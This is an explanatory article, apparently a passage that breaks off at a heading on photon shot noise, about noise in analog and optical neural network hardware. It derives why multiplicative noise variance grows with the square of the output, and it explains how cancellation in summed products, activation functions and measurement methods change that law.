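# Noise in analog neural network hardware: why proportional noise grows with the square of the output, and what it means for reliability

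## What is analog neural network hardware, and where does its noise come from?

Analog neural network hardware runs neural networks using continuous physical quantities, such as electric current, charge or the intensity of light, instead of binary digits. A digital chip stores the number 0.7 as a string of ones and zeros and multiplies it with logic circuits, while an analog device might store it as 0.7 volts and multiply it using a physical law. Companies and laboratories pursue it mainly because it could cut the energy that AI systems use. Its main weakness is noise. Every voltage and beam of light fluctuates a little, so the same network gives a slightly different result each time it runs on the same input.

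### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a chain of layers, and a layer is a group of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies every output of the previous layer by a number of its own, the weight of that connection, and adds up the products. It then adds a constant, the bias, and puts the total through an activation function, a fixed curve that turns the total into the neuron's output. With inputs y₁, y₂ and so on, weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and bias b:

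x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + b, and output = f(x)

Take a neuron with inputs 0.5 and 0.8, weights 0.6 and −0.25, and bias 0.1. Its total is 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.20. The ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this neuron's output is 0.20. Another common choice is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. Without the bend in these curves, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer.

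Training sets a neural network's weights. Running the trained network on new inputs, called inference, leaves the weights unchanged and consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each needs a million multiplications but only 1,000 uses of the activation function. The industry analyst Jon Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, puts matrix multiplication, the mathematical name for these weighted sums, at 95% to 99% of all inference operations. Hardware that did only matrix multiplication, but did it efficiently, would therefore handle most of the work.

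### Multiplication with currents and with light

The usual analog multiplier is a crossbar, a grid of row and column wires with a small memory device at each crossing. Each device stores one weight as its conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a device equals voltage times conductance, so each device multiplies an input by a weight. The currents from all the devices on a column add in the column wire. For example, if two rows carry 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and their devices on a column have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens, the currents are 2 and 3 microamperes and the column carries 5 microamperes. All the columns do this at the same time, so an array of 512 rows and 256 columns performs 131,072 multiplications in one step. Engineers call this in-memory computing because the calculation happens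 inside the memory that holds the weights.

A conductance cannot be negative, but many weights are, so designers commonly store each weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices on separate columns and subtract one column's current from the other's. At the edges of the array, a digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns each input number into a voltage or a pulse, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns each column's current back into a number. When a layer is too large for one array, designers split its weights into tiles, and digital logic adds up the partial results.

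Analog hardware can use electric charge or light instead of current. The American company EnCharge adds up charge using switched capacitors. In optical systems, the brightness of a beam stands for the input. The beam passes through an element that transmits a certain fraction of it, the weight, and a detector measures the total brightness of many such beams. The British company Lumai takes a similar approach, according to *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology* on Photonics Online, encoding numbers as light intensity and doing the arithmetic with passive parts such as lenses.

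None of these devices runs a whole modern network alone. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) place only the layers with constant weights on the arrays. They leave attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to each other, to digital circuits because it multiplies two sets of numbers that are both produced during the run. In *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026), Taner Ozcelik, the chief executive of the analog chip company Mythic, described the same division of labor, with the analog part handling "95% of the problem" and a digital partner the remaining 5%.

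### The case for analog, and the hardware of 2026

Analog hardware is expected to save energy more by moving less data than by doing arithmetic more efficiently. A conventional chip stores the weights in one place and calculates in another, and Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) point out in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* that for many workloads, moving a byte can take more energy than calculating with it. An analog array calculates where the weights are stored, so it doesn't have to move them. Karfakis and Gupta cite projections of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an Nvidia A100, a digital AI processor, for models that fit on the arrays.

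Those are projections for complete systems, and the converters, the calibration and the parts that stay digital all reduce the gain, as Xu and colleagues warn. EnCharge's figures give an idea of how much. Its founder cites 150 trillion operations per second per watt for the matrix multiplication alone in published chips, while Peddie calculates about 24 for the whole device from the rating of EnCharge's EN100 card. Memory, data movement and control account for the loss of the other five-sixths.

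Recent hardware is mostly in prototypes, early access and pilots. The most ambitious prototype comes from IBM and the memory maker Micron. In *3D-NAND-CIM*, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) bonded a logic chip onto flash memory, the kind of storage found in phones, which made room for 24 million weights. They stored an image classifier with 11 million weights on the chip and ran all its multiplications there, with the rest in software. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, it got 95.96% right, against 96.39% for the same network entirely in software. With a hundred classes, the gap widened from 0.43 to 3.23 percentage points. The other analog chips in their comparison hold between 64 thousand and 76 million weights, whereas large language models have billions.

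EnCharge announced a commercial chip, the EN100, in May 2025. By November 2026 it had announced no shipments and published no price or benchmarks, and Peddie treats the chip as "pre-volume". According to Peddie's *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (2026), TetraMem, whose chips store weights in resistive memory, has sent the design of its 12-nanometer MLX300 for manufacture, and its earlier MLX200 has passed tests in silicon.

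Optical processors are at a similar stage. The German company Q.ANT ships servers to selected partners, and a German supercomputing center received one of its processors for evaluation in 2025 (*German Supercomputing Center Deploys World's First Photonic AI Processor*, Optics & Photonics News). In November 2026 Q.ANT showed a newer model running a language model alongside a graphics processor, and it plans commercial systems that combine its two latest generations for the second half of 2027 (*Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, Photonics Online). The UK's research funding agency ARIA will test Lumai's servers in a commercial data center. Lumai advertises a 90% saving in data center power, but this is a company projection until those results are in. The American firm Lightmatter described a working optical processor in *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) but presented it as research, and its products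 are for connecting chips.

### Why small disturbances matter

A digital wire has two valid states, for example 0 volts and 1 volt, and the next circuit reads anything above about half a volt as a 1. If interference lowers a 1 to 0.95 volts, that circuit still reads a 1 and sends out a full 1 volt, which removes the error. On an analog wire, every voltage in the working range is a valid value, so if interference raises 0.50 volts to 0.55, everything downstream calculates with 0.55.

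Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021), in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, estimate that a computer's binary signal is corrupted about once in ten days at a clock rate of 1 gigahertz, and note that the laws of physics require extra energy for an error rate this low. Symbolic programs need that reliability because one wrong bit can ruin them. Neural networks may need less of it because they spread information over many neurons, and specialized digital chips already run them at a precision of 2 to 6 bits. Analog hardware goes further and accepts an error in every operation. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how large the errors are and how they behave, and describing both takes a few terms from statistics.

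Suppose an analog neuron gets the same input five times and outputs 0.51, 0.47, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49. The mean is 0.50, and the deviations from it are 0.01, −0.03, 0, 0.03 and −0.01. The variance is the average of their squares, 0.0004. Its square root, 0.02, is the standard deviation, which has the same unit as the output and gives the typical size of an error. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the mean divided by the standard deviation, here 0.50 / 0.02 = 25. Electrical engineers often give SNR in decibels, and a ratio of 25 is about 28 decibels.

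Five runs give only a rough estimate. Semenova and colleagues repeat each input 300 times in their simulations. They also assume the noise is Gaussian, meaning it follows a bell curve in which small errors are common and large ones rare. For the neuron above, about 95% of outputs would lie within two standard deviations of the mean, between 0.46 and 0.54.

### Where the error enters

Some of the error arises before the calculation begins. A DAC can produce only a limited number of signal levels, so it rounds each input to the nearest one. It also clips inputs that exceed its range.

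Electrons move randomly in any conductor, which causes thermal noise in the array and the amplifiers around it. Memory cells add read noise because their conductance varies slightly from one read to the next. Current is voltage times conductance, so the same variation in conductance causes a larger error in current when the input voltage is higher.

Other disturbances come from sources that many neurons share. The supply voltage may sag, or the temperature of the chip may shift. Many designs collect charge or light for a set time, so a clock error that keeps the window open 1% too long makes the result 1% too large. In optical hardware, the brightness of the light source also fluctuates.

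The ADC at the output is often the tightest bottleneck, because precise ADCs take up a lot of chip area and use a lot of energy. A 4-bit ADC has 16 levels. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1.5, they lie 0.1 apart, so rounding can shift a result by up to 0.05, and an output of 2.0 is cut to 1.5. A wider range would avoid cutting off the large value but make the rounding coarser for all the others. The ADCs on the IBM and Micron chip count how often a small capacitor fills with charge, and they process each input in several steps, one bit at a time. Charge left in a partly filled capacitor at the end of a step normally goes uncounted. When Narayanan and colleagues kept this charge in the capacitor for the next step, the error of the whole calculation fell markedly.

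### Noise and fixed errors

Thermal noise, read noise and flickering light vary from run to run, but other errors persist. When a chip writes a weight into a memory cell, the conductance never exactly matches its target, and this programming error remains until the chip rewrites the cell. The conductance also moves slowly away from its written value over hours and days, which engineers call drift. Rounding in a converter is closer to a fixed error than to noise, since the same analog value always rounds to the same level.

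Repeated runs separate the two kinds. Suppose the neuron with the mean of 0.50 should have produced 0.48, because one of its weights came out too large. Averaging a thousand runs would remove most of the random scatter but leave the error of 0.02. Neither the standard deviation nor the SNR would reveal it. Each chip therefore has its own error pattern, which persists from run to run, and simulations that draw new errors for every run miss this. *RACE-AIMC* (2026), a simulation study of when to trust an analog chip with a given input, keeps each simulated chip's pattern fixed across runs for that reason.

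Published error figures often combine noise with other errors. Narayanan and colleagues report an error of 4.1% for their chip, which is the standard deviation of the difference between measured and correct outputs, divided by the largest correct output. This figure includes programming error, rounding and voltage lost along the wires as well as true noise, and it is relative to the largest output, whereas SNR uses the mean, so a reader cannot convert one into the other.

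### Four kinds of noise

Two properties matter most for noise that changes from run to run. The first is whether its size depends on the signal. Additive noise has the same size for every signal. With a standard deviation of 0.02, an output of 1.0 typically lands between 0.98 and 1.02, and an output of 0.1 between 0.08 and 0.12. Multiplicative noise is proportional to the signal. At 2%, the output of 1.0 varies by the same amount as before, but the output of 0.1 typically stays between 0.098 and 0.102. The variance of additive noise is therefore constant, while the variance of multiplicative noise grows with the square of the output. The same physical cause can produce either kind. Thermal noise from a resistor can add to a signal, which makes it additive, but Semenova and colleagues note that if the resistor sets an amplifier's gain, the gain fluctuates and the noise becomes multiplicative.

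The other property is whether neurons share the noise. Uncorrelated noise is independent for each neuron, while correlated noise is the same for all neurons in a layer at a given moment, as when the supply voltage dips. The difference matters when a later neuron averages over many earlier ones. If it averages 100 neurons whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 each, uncorrelated errors largely cancel, and the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.002. Correlated errors don't cancel, so the standard deviation stays at 0.02.

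The two properties combine into four kinds of noise, each with a known physical example:

| | Uncorrelated | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Noise of the detector that reads out an optical network | Error in a reference signal that a chip subtracts from every column |
| Multiplicative | Timing jitter in the camera of an optical network | Fluctuating brightness of the laser that lights all neurons |

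Three of these examples come from a real optical network. In *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks*, Semenova, Porte and colleagues (2019) separately examined its laser, spatial light modulator (a programmable screen that sets the brightness of each neuron), camera and detector. The laser and the modulator both caused correlated multiplicative noise, but the modulator caused much more. The modulator also added uncorrelated additive noise, so a single component can cause more than one kind.

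## Why does proportional noise grow with the square of the output?

In a single neuron with only multiplicative noise, the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to the output. An output ten times as large therefore has ten times the standard deviation and a hundred times the variance, because variance is the square of the standard deviation.

Real neurons also have additive noise and receive noisy signals, but these effects only add terms to the square law. In an analog array, each output is a sum of many products, and the law can fail if each product has its own error.

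### The law for one neuron

Let x be the output that a neuron would give without noise, and y the output it actually gives. In 2019, Semenova and colleagues described the neurons of their optical network with a model that the group has kept in its later papers:

y = x·(1 + √(2D_M)·ξ) + √(2D_A)·ξ′

Here ξ and ξ′ are independent random numbers, drawn anew in every run from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise intensities D_M and D_A determine how strongly they act. Multiplying ξ by √(2D_M) gives it a variance of 2D_M, so a source with intensity D has variance 2D. The factor of 2 is only a convention, but leaving it out makes the calculated SNR 41% too high.

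The bracket acts as a gain that fluctuates around 1. *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning* (2025) explains that the 1 is there because ξ averages zero, so multiplying the signal by ξ alone could wipe it out. With D_M = 10⁻³, √(2D_M) is about 0.045, and the gain lies between 0.955 and 1.045 in about two-thirds of runs.

To find the variance, multiply out the bracket:

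y = x + x·√(2D_M)·ξ + √(2D_A)·ξ′

When the hardware repeats the same input, x stays the same, so it adds nothing to the variance. The two noise terms average zero, so x sets the mean.

The term with ξ is a random number multiplied by a constant, x·√(2D_M). Multiplying by a constant c makes every deviation c times as large, so every squared deviation becomes c² times as large. This term therefore has a variance of 2D_M·x², which is the source of the square in the law. By the same rule, the term with ξ′ has a variance of 2D_A.

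The variances of independent random numbers add up. Squaring the sum of two deviations gives the two squares plus a cross term, and the cross term averages zero because a positive ξ is as likely to meet a negative ξ′ as a positive one. The result is:

Var(y) = 2D_A + 2D_M·x²

With additive noise alone, a graph of variance against mean output is a horizontal line at 2D_A. With multiplicative noise alone, it is a parabola that starts at zero. With both, the parabola is raised by 2D_A. Its lowest point marks the noise floor, which has a standard deviation of √(2D_A) and remains when the signal is zero. Plotting the variance against the square of the mean gives a straight line with an intercept of 2D_A and a slope of 2D_M, so one graph gives both noise intensities.

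For purely multiplicative noise, the standard deviation is always the same fraction of the signal, even though the variance grows with the square of the signal. If the output is in volts, the standard deviation is also in volts and can be compared with it directly, while the variance is in volts squared and cannot.

### The signal-to-noise curve

Dividing the mean output by the standard deviation gives the SNR:

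SNR = x / √(2D_A + 2D_M·x²)

Semenova and colleagues simulated a neuron with D_A = 10⁻⁴ and D_M = 10⁻³, values based on their optical experiment. For these intensities the formula gives:

| Output | Additive variance | Multiplicative variance | Standard deviation | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0000002 | 0.014 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 0.015 | 6.7 |
| 0.316 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.020 | 15.8 |
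| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 21.3 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.447 | 22.3 |

At small outputs nearly all the noise is additive, so its standard deviation barely changes and the SNR rises linearly, as x/√(2D_A). At large outputs the additive part is negligible, so x cancels from the fraction and the SNR levels off at the SNR ceiling, 1/√(2D_M), which is 22.4 here.

The two regimes meet at x = √(D_A/D_M), where the additive and multiplicative variances are equal. With these intensities, the crossover output is 0.316, and the SNR there is 71% of its ceiling.

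A designer can use the crossover to judge whether a stronger signal is worth the extra energy. Doubling the output from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the SNR from 6.7 to 12.0, while doubling it from 1 to 2 raises it only from 21.3 to 22.1. Beyond the crossover, the only way to raise the SNR much is to reduce the multiplicative noise, and doubling the SNR ceiling requires cutting D_M to a quarter of its value. Reducing the additive noise lowers the crossover but doesn't change the ceiling. If D_A fell to 10⁻⁶, the crossover would drop to 0.032 and the ceiling would still be 22.4.

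The activation function does not change this curve as long as the noise enters after it. In their 2021 study of nonlinear neurons, Semenova and colleagues found the same rise and ceiling as for linear ones. But the activation function does determine which outputs occur. Their S-shaped function pushed most outputs toward 0, where the SNR is lowest, or 1, where it is nearly highest. An average SNR for a whole layer can therefore hide a large group of neurons with almost no usable signal.

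A constant offset in the output can also distort the SNR, because the mean includes it. Suppose a neuron carries a signal of 0.1 on top of a fixed offset of 1, and the noise acts on both. The output is 1.1, its standard deviation is 0.051, and the formula gives an SNR of 21.5, but the signal is only about twice the standard deviation. Without the offset, the same signal would have an SNR of 6.7. For this reason, Semenova and colleagues subtracted the constant part of the output before calculating any SNR in their 2019 study.

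The example also shows that constant signals add multiplicative noise in proportion to their size, even though they carry no information. Karfakis and Gupta keep much of this constant signal out of the array by calculating the average of each input in advance, subtracting it before the analog multiplication and adding its contribution back digitally. In two of the three networks they examined, the image classifier ResNet-50 and the language model Qwen3-1.7B, this fixed part made up between a quarter and a third of the total squared input. They measured the benefit only for rounding and clipping in the ADC, which fell in all three networks. The benefit for multiplicative noise follows from the law above.

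### Noise from earlier stages

So far x has been an exact number, but in a real network it comes from earlier neurons and fluctuates too. Let m be its mean and Var(x) its variance. The gain has mean 1 and variance 2D_M.

The variance of any quantity is its mean square minus the square of its mean. The mean square of x is m² + Var(x), and the mean square of the gain is 1 + 2D_M. If the two are independent, the mean square of their product is (m² + Var(x))·(1 + 2D_M). Subtracting m² and adding the additive noise gives:

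Var(y) = 2D_A + 2D_M·m² + (1 + 2D_M)·Var(x)

The new term has two parts. The neuron passes on all the incoming variance, which accounts for the 1. The fluctuating gain also acts on the incoming fluctuations, which adds 2D_M·Var(x), only 0.2% of the incoming variance at D_M = 10⁻³.

With a mean of 0.5, an incoming standard deviation of 0.02 and the same intensities as before, the neuron's own noise contributes 0.0002 + 0.0005 to the variance, and the incoming noise contributes 0.0004. The total variance is 0.0011, which gives an SNR of 15, compared with 19 for a clean input.

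*Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks* (Semenova and Brunner, 2022) gives the variance for multiplicative noise in its main text as 2D_M·(m² + Var(x)). This formula includes the small term 2D_M·Var(x) but leaves out Var(x) itself. In the example above, with multiplicative noise only, it gives 0.0005 instead of the correct 0.0009.

A perfect neuron with D_M = 0 should pass on whatever noise it receives, but the short formula wrongly gives it a variance of zero. This error doesn't affect the paper's conclusions, because the next sentence turns to the case without incoming noise and the appendix has the full expression. It does matter to anyone who uses the short formula to follow noise from one stage to the next.

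### A simulated test

Semenova (2024), in *Impact of white Gaussian internal noise on analog echo-state neural networks*, checked the law on complete echo-state networks. An echo-state network has one large layer, the reservoir, whose neurons feed their outputs back to each other through random, fixed connections. Training adjusts only the weights that lead to the output neuron. Each of her networks had 500 reservoir neurons and learned to predict the next value of a chaotic time series.

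For this test, Semenova put noise only into the output neuron, so Var(x) was zero. She fed in 1,000 points of the series, repeated each 300 times, and calculated the mean and variance of the output for every point. She did this once with additive noise and once with multiplicative noise, both with an intensity of 0.001.

The variance stayed constant at 2D_A, or 0.002, under additive noise and followed the parabola 0.002·x² under multiplicative noise, where x is the output. The output series runs from about 0.4 to 1.4, so the law predicts a multiplicative variance between about 0.0003 and 0.004. The two variances are equal at an output of 1. Three networks with different reservoir connections showed the same pattern, because all the noise arose in the output neuron and the connections before it made no difference.

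The average variance also rose in proportion to the noise intensity, as expected from the law. At an intensity of 0.1, the highest Semenova discusses for this case, the mean squared error was about 0.2, matching 2D_A. She calls this error adequate, but it corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.45 in a signal with a range of only about 1.

Semenova's program generated the noise with the same equation from which the law follows, so the agreement confirms the derivation but cannot show whether a physical device obeys the law. The points also scatter a little around the curves. A variance estimated from 300 repetitions is typically off by about 8%, so a laboratory looking for small departures from the law would need many more repetitions.

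### What happens when the output is a sum

Let t₁, t₂, … be the noise-free products that a column of an analog array adds up, so that the correct output is x = t₁ + t₂ + ⋯. Both the weights and the products can be positive or negative. Let σ be the relative size of the multiplicative noise, so that σ² = 2D_M.

In one case, a single gain error multiplies the whole sum. An amplifier at the end of the column can cause this, and so can a light source whose flicker affects every input equally. The output is (1 + σξ)·(t₁ + t₂ + …), and its variance is σ²·x², the same square law as for one neuron.

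In the other case, every product has its own independent error, for example because the conductance of every memory cell fluctuates separately. The output is now t₁·(1 + σξ₁) + t₂·(1 + σξ₂) + …, and each product contributes a variance of σ² times its own square. Independent variances add, so the total is:

Var(y) = σ²·(t₁² + t₂² + …)

The sum of the squares generally differs from the square of the sum. Squaring removes the minus signs, so products that cancel in the output do not cancel in the variance.

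Consider 100 products of size 0.01. If all of them are positive, they add up to 1. If half are negative, they add up to 0. With separate errors, the variance is 100·0.0001·σ² = 0.01σ² either way. With a shared gain error, it is σ² in the first case and 0 in the second. For σ = 0.0447, the value that corresponds to D_M = 10⁻³, the numbers are:

| Positive and negative products | Output | Standard deviation, shared gain error | Standard deviation, separate errors |
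|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 1 | 0.0447 | 0.0045 |
| 55 and 45 | 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| 50 and 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.0045 |

With a shared gain error, the SNR is 22.4 at every output except zero. With separate errors, it is 224 when all the products have the same sign, because independent errors largely average out. It falls to 22.4 at an output of 0.1 and to zero at an output of zero.

The column with separate errors behaves as if its noise were additive, even though each error is multiplicative. A flat variance curve at the output therefore does not prove that the noise source is additive.

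Such cancellation is normal in trained networks. Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) trained several small networks to recognize handwritten digits and list their weight statistics in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*. In the network with one hidden layer, the weights from the image to that layer average 0.0027 but have a typical size of 0.26. Positive and negative weights balance almost completely, so a neuron's output is often much smaller than the products that are added to make it.

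### The rule tested on a convolutional network

Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025) tested both cases in simulation in *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks*. Their network slides small filters over an image of a handwritten digit to get the values of 3,380 intermediate neurons, then computes ten weighted sums, one for each possible digit. They added noise to the intermediate neurons of the trained network, ran each of 10,000 test images 100 times, and plotted the variance of every output against its mean.

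When all the intermediate neurons shared the same multiplicative noise, the points lay on the parabola 2D_M·x². When each neuron had its own noise, the points formed a cloud, and the authors describe its level as hard to predict. Calculating it requires the individual outputs of the intermediate neurons, which can't be worked out from the final output alone.

Kolesnikov and Semenova also derived the two additive cases. With weights w_j and noise-free inputs x_j, the four rules for a sum are:

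| Noise in the inputs of the sum | Variance of the sum | Depends on the signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative, shared by all inputs | 2D_M·(Σ w_j·x_j)² | Yes, as the square of the output |
| Multiplicative, separate for each input | 2D_M·Σ (w_j·x_j)² | Yes, but not through the output alone |
| Additive, shared by all inputs | 2D_A·(Σ w_j)² | No |
| Additive, separate for each input | 2D_A·Σ w_j² | No |

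When Semenova moved the noise into the reservoir of her echo-state networks, separate additive and separate multiplicative noise produced almost the same variance. She attributes this to the reservoir neurons' outputs x_j all being close to 1, which makes the products w_j·x_j nearly equal to the weights w_j and the two variance formulas nearly identical. The simulated variances were well above what either formula predicts because the reservoir also feeds its earlier noise back into itself.

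In their conclusion, Kolesnikov and Semenova state the square law for multiplicative noise in general, although their formulas give it only for shared multiplicative noise. They therefore recommend that networks with any multiplicative noise avoid a common type of layer that passes on only the largest value in each group of four neurons, because larger outputs increase the variance quadratically.

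This advice is doubtful even for shared noise. If a layer doubles the output, the variance quadruples, but the standard deviation only doubles, so the SNR stays the same. Larger outputs would even help against additive noise that enters later. Without noise, the network with this layer also got more of the test images right, 96.65% against 92.66% for a version that averaged each group.

### Noise in the memory cells

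In an analog array, the size of each cell's error may depend on the cell's conductance. *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* (Xiao, Feinberg and colleagues, 2021) compares two simple models. In the first, the error is proportional to the conductance, which leads to the sum of squared products above. In the second, the size of the error is the same for every cell. Each cell then contributes its conductance error times its input, so the variance of the column's output is proportional to the sum of the squared inputs.

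Karfakis and Gupta write the error of a whole array in the same way, as the matrix of weight errors multiplied by the input. The output does not appear in the formula. A cell that stores a weight of zero still adds noise whenever its input is large.

Even with proportional errors, the way a chip stores its weights matters, because the noise is proportional to the conductance, not to the weight it represents. Suppose a chip shifts all weights upward to avoid negative conductances, so that 50 microsiemens represents a weight of zero, and later subtracts the shift. With 2% read noise, the conductance of a zero-weight cell fluctuates by 1 microsiemens. At 0.1 volts, this produces 0.1 microamperes of current noise per cell, and 100 such cells give a standard deviation of 1 microampere around a correct result of zero.

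The noise nearly disappears if the chip instead stores each weight in a pair of cells and leaves both at their lowest conductance for a weight of zero. For the classifier ResNet-50, Xiao and colleagues calculated that shifted weights need an average conductance of about half the maximum, while storing them in pairs of cells can reduce the average by orders of magnitude. They simulated programming errors, but they expect read noise to behave similarly.

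In both models, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of cells if the cells have errors of similar size. Xiao and colleagues simulated ResNet-50 with columns that add up as many as 4,608 inputs, and the combined error of the largest columns is about 68 times that of a single cell. The signal grows by a factor of 4,608 if all the products are positive and similar in size, which improves the SNR, but it may be no larger than the noise if the products mostly cancel.

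IBM's simulation software for analog chips models noise in the cells separately from noise added after the sum. *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training* (2023) describes one setting for fluctuations of the weights and another for noise from the circuits at the end of a column, which the software treats as additive with a fixed standard deviation. To save time, the software adds the effect of the weight fluctuations directly to the output instead of changing the stored weights. This works because a sum of independent Gaussian errors is itself Gaussian, so one random number with the right variance can replace hundreds.

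### When the square law is true

The variance follows the square of the output exactly when one random gain multiplies the complete output, the relative size of the gain's fluctuations does not depend on the signal, and there is no other noise. Additive noise adds a constant 2D_A to the variance, and incoming noise adds another (1 + 2D_M)·Var(x). This last term can differ between inputs, and the variance then no longer follows a clean parabola.

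In some physical processes, the relative size of the noise changes with the signal. For example, when the only noise in light is the unavoidable randomness of its photons, the SNR grows with the square root of the number of photons (*Quantum-limited stochastic optical neural networks operating at a few quanta per activation*, 2023), so the variance grows only in proportion to the signal.

The random gain must also act after the activation function. Maksimov and colleagues compared networks with noise after the activation function to networks with noise in the weighted sum before it. If the gain error acts on the sum, its effect on the output depends on the slope of the activation function at that point. The variance of the output is approximately the variance of the sum times the square of the slope.

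For a ReLU with a clearly positive sum, the slope is 1, so noise in the sum reaches the output unchanged and the square law still holds. For a sigmoid, the noise differs greatly from the square law. A sum of 2 gives an output of 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12, but the slope and the size of the error in the sum are the same at both points. With D_M = 10⁻³, both outputs therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.009, while the square law would give 0.039 for the larger output and 0.005 for the smaller one. At a sum of zero, the output is 0.5 and has no multiplicative noise. Maksimov and colleagues found that their networks, which used sigmoids, were consistently more accurate with the noise before the activation function than after it.

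Separate errors in the products can also produce a perfect parabola, but only when the experiment varies the strength of a single input pattern. Dimming the pattern to a tenth of its strength shrinks every product tenfold and the variance a hundredfold. In the example with 100 equal positive products, the measured curve would have an apparent SNR ceiling of 224. A different pattern with the same output could have a much higher variance if more of its products cancel. Only measurements with many different patterns can show whether the noise depends on the output or on the individual products.

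## Which noise laws do real devices follow?

Few devices follow the additive or the multiplicative law exactly. Most show a mixture of the two, and in some the variance grows in direct proportion to the signal, which neither law predicts. In memory arrays, a cell's noise can be proportional to its input voltage without being proportional to the weight it stores, so the law also depends on which of the two changes.

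### How to measure a noise law

An experimenter sends the same input through a device many times and calculates the mean and variance of the outputs. Repeating this with inputs of other strengths gives a graph of variance against mean. Additive noise gives the horizontal line from the previous section, multiplicative noise gives the parabola, and a variance proportional to the signal gives a sloping straight line. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies a value by ten, all three become straight lines, with slopes of 0 for additive noise, 1 for a variance proportional to the signal and 2 for multiplicative noise.

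A mixture of additive and multiplicative noise can be mistaken for a different noise law. At the crossover output, where the two are equally strong, the curve of variance against output has a slope of exactly 1 on logarithmic axes. Measurements in a narrow range around that point would suggest a variance proportional to the signal, although neither noise source behaves that way. To avoid this mistake, the experimenter can measure the noise floor with the signal switched off, subtract it, and cover a wide range of signals.

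The standard estimate of the variance from K repeats divides the sum of the squared deviations by K − 1. *A comparative study of methods to estimate conversion gain* (2023) also uses this estimate. Dividing by K gives a slightly low result, because the mean of a few readings lies closer to those readings than the true mean does. For the five outputs in the first section, dividing by K − 1 instead of K raises the variance from 0.0004 to 0.0005.

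If the noise is Gaussian, the typical relative error of this estimate is √(2/(K − 1)), which gives 71% for 5 repeats, the 8% for 300 repeats in the previous section, and 1% for 20,000. A stronger signal doesn't reduce this error. *Computing the Electronic Gain for Detectors Read Out Up-The-Ramp* (2025) explains that in astronomical detectors, brighter light increases the variance, but the uncertainty of that variance grows equally fast, so only more measurements reduce the relative error.

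Even a perfect graph of the variance leaves out fixed errors, such as programming error, because they add nothing to the variance. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to separate programming error from other errors. Phase-change memory stores a weight in a material that conducts well when its atoms form a crystal and poorly when they are disordered. The team wrote a random weight matrix into each of the chip's 64 arrays, sent in 2,048 random inputs, and calculated which matrix would best explain the outputs. The difference between this matrix and the intended one is approximately the programming error. The remaining error includes read noise, converter distortion and voltage lost along the wires.

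When the team used one memory device per weight, programming error made up nearly all of the total error. A graph of variance against mean would not have shown most of the error in that chip's results.

Experimenters must also record several outputs at the same moment to find out whether noise is correlated between neurons. The correlation coefficient of two outputs is 0 if their noise is unrelated and 1 if it always rises and falls together.

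### Optical networks

In the optical network described in the first section, Semenova and colleagues found multiplicative noise from the camera and the laser, additive noise from the detector, and both from the light modulator. The later paper *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning* takes its additive and multiplicative noise from this experiment, but varies the intensities so that the results apply to other hardware too. This does not extend the results to devices whose noise has a different form.

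A second optical system tests the square law more directly. In *Probabilistic Photonic Computing with Chaotic Light*, Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Borras and colleagues (2024) used light whose many frequencies interfere, so that its brightness fluctuates randomly. They wanted strong noise because their network uses it as a source of random numbers to estimate the uncertainty of its answers.

With almost no light, the readout's constant electronic noise dominated, and the outputs followed a bell curve. As the light grew brighter, fluctuations proportional to the mean became the main source of noise. At the highest brightness, the spread shrank again because the detector had reached its maximum voltage. Such saturation can make a device look less noisy than it is, because it also cuts off part of the signal. The team read out four wavelengths at once and found correlation coefficients below 0.01,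 so the noise in the four channels was practically independent.

Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, gives the law for the light in this experiment, in which he took part. For an average of n photons per measurement:

Var = n + n²/M

M is roughly the number of independent fluctuations that the detector averages over during one measurement, here about 10.64. With 1,000 photons, the first term is 1,000 and the second about 94,000, so nearly all of the noise variance follows the square law. The standard deviation is 31% of the signal, and the SNR ceiling is 3.3, compared with 22.4 for Semenova's intensities.

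Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues also sent the light through an optical weight that transmits 60% of it. The mean fell to 60% of its earlier value, but the standard deviation fell by a smaller proportion, because the electronic noise is added after the weight and so stayed the same.

Another test compared sending a signal with a mean of 1 as one strong pulse and as nine weak ones, adding up nine readings in both cases. The standard deviation was 0.45 for the single pulse and 0.28 for the nine. Purely multiplicative noise would have fallen to a third, 0.15. The drop was smaller mainly because the nine readings also added constant noise.

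### Photon shot noise

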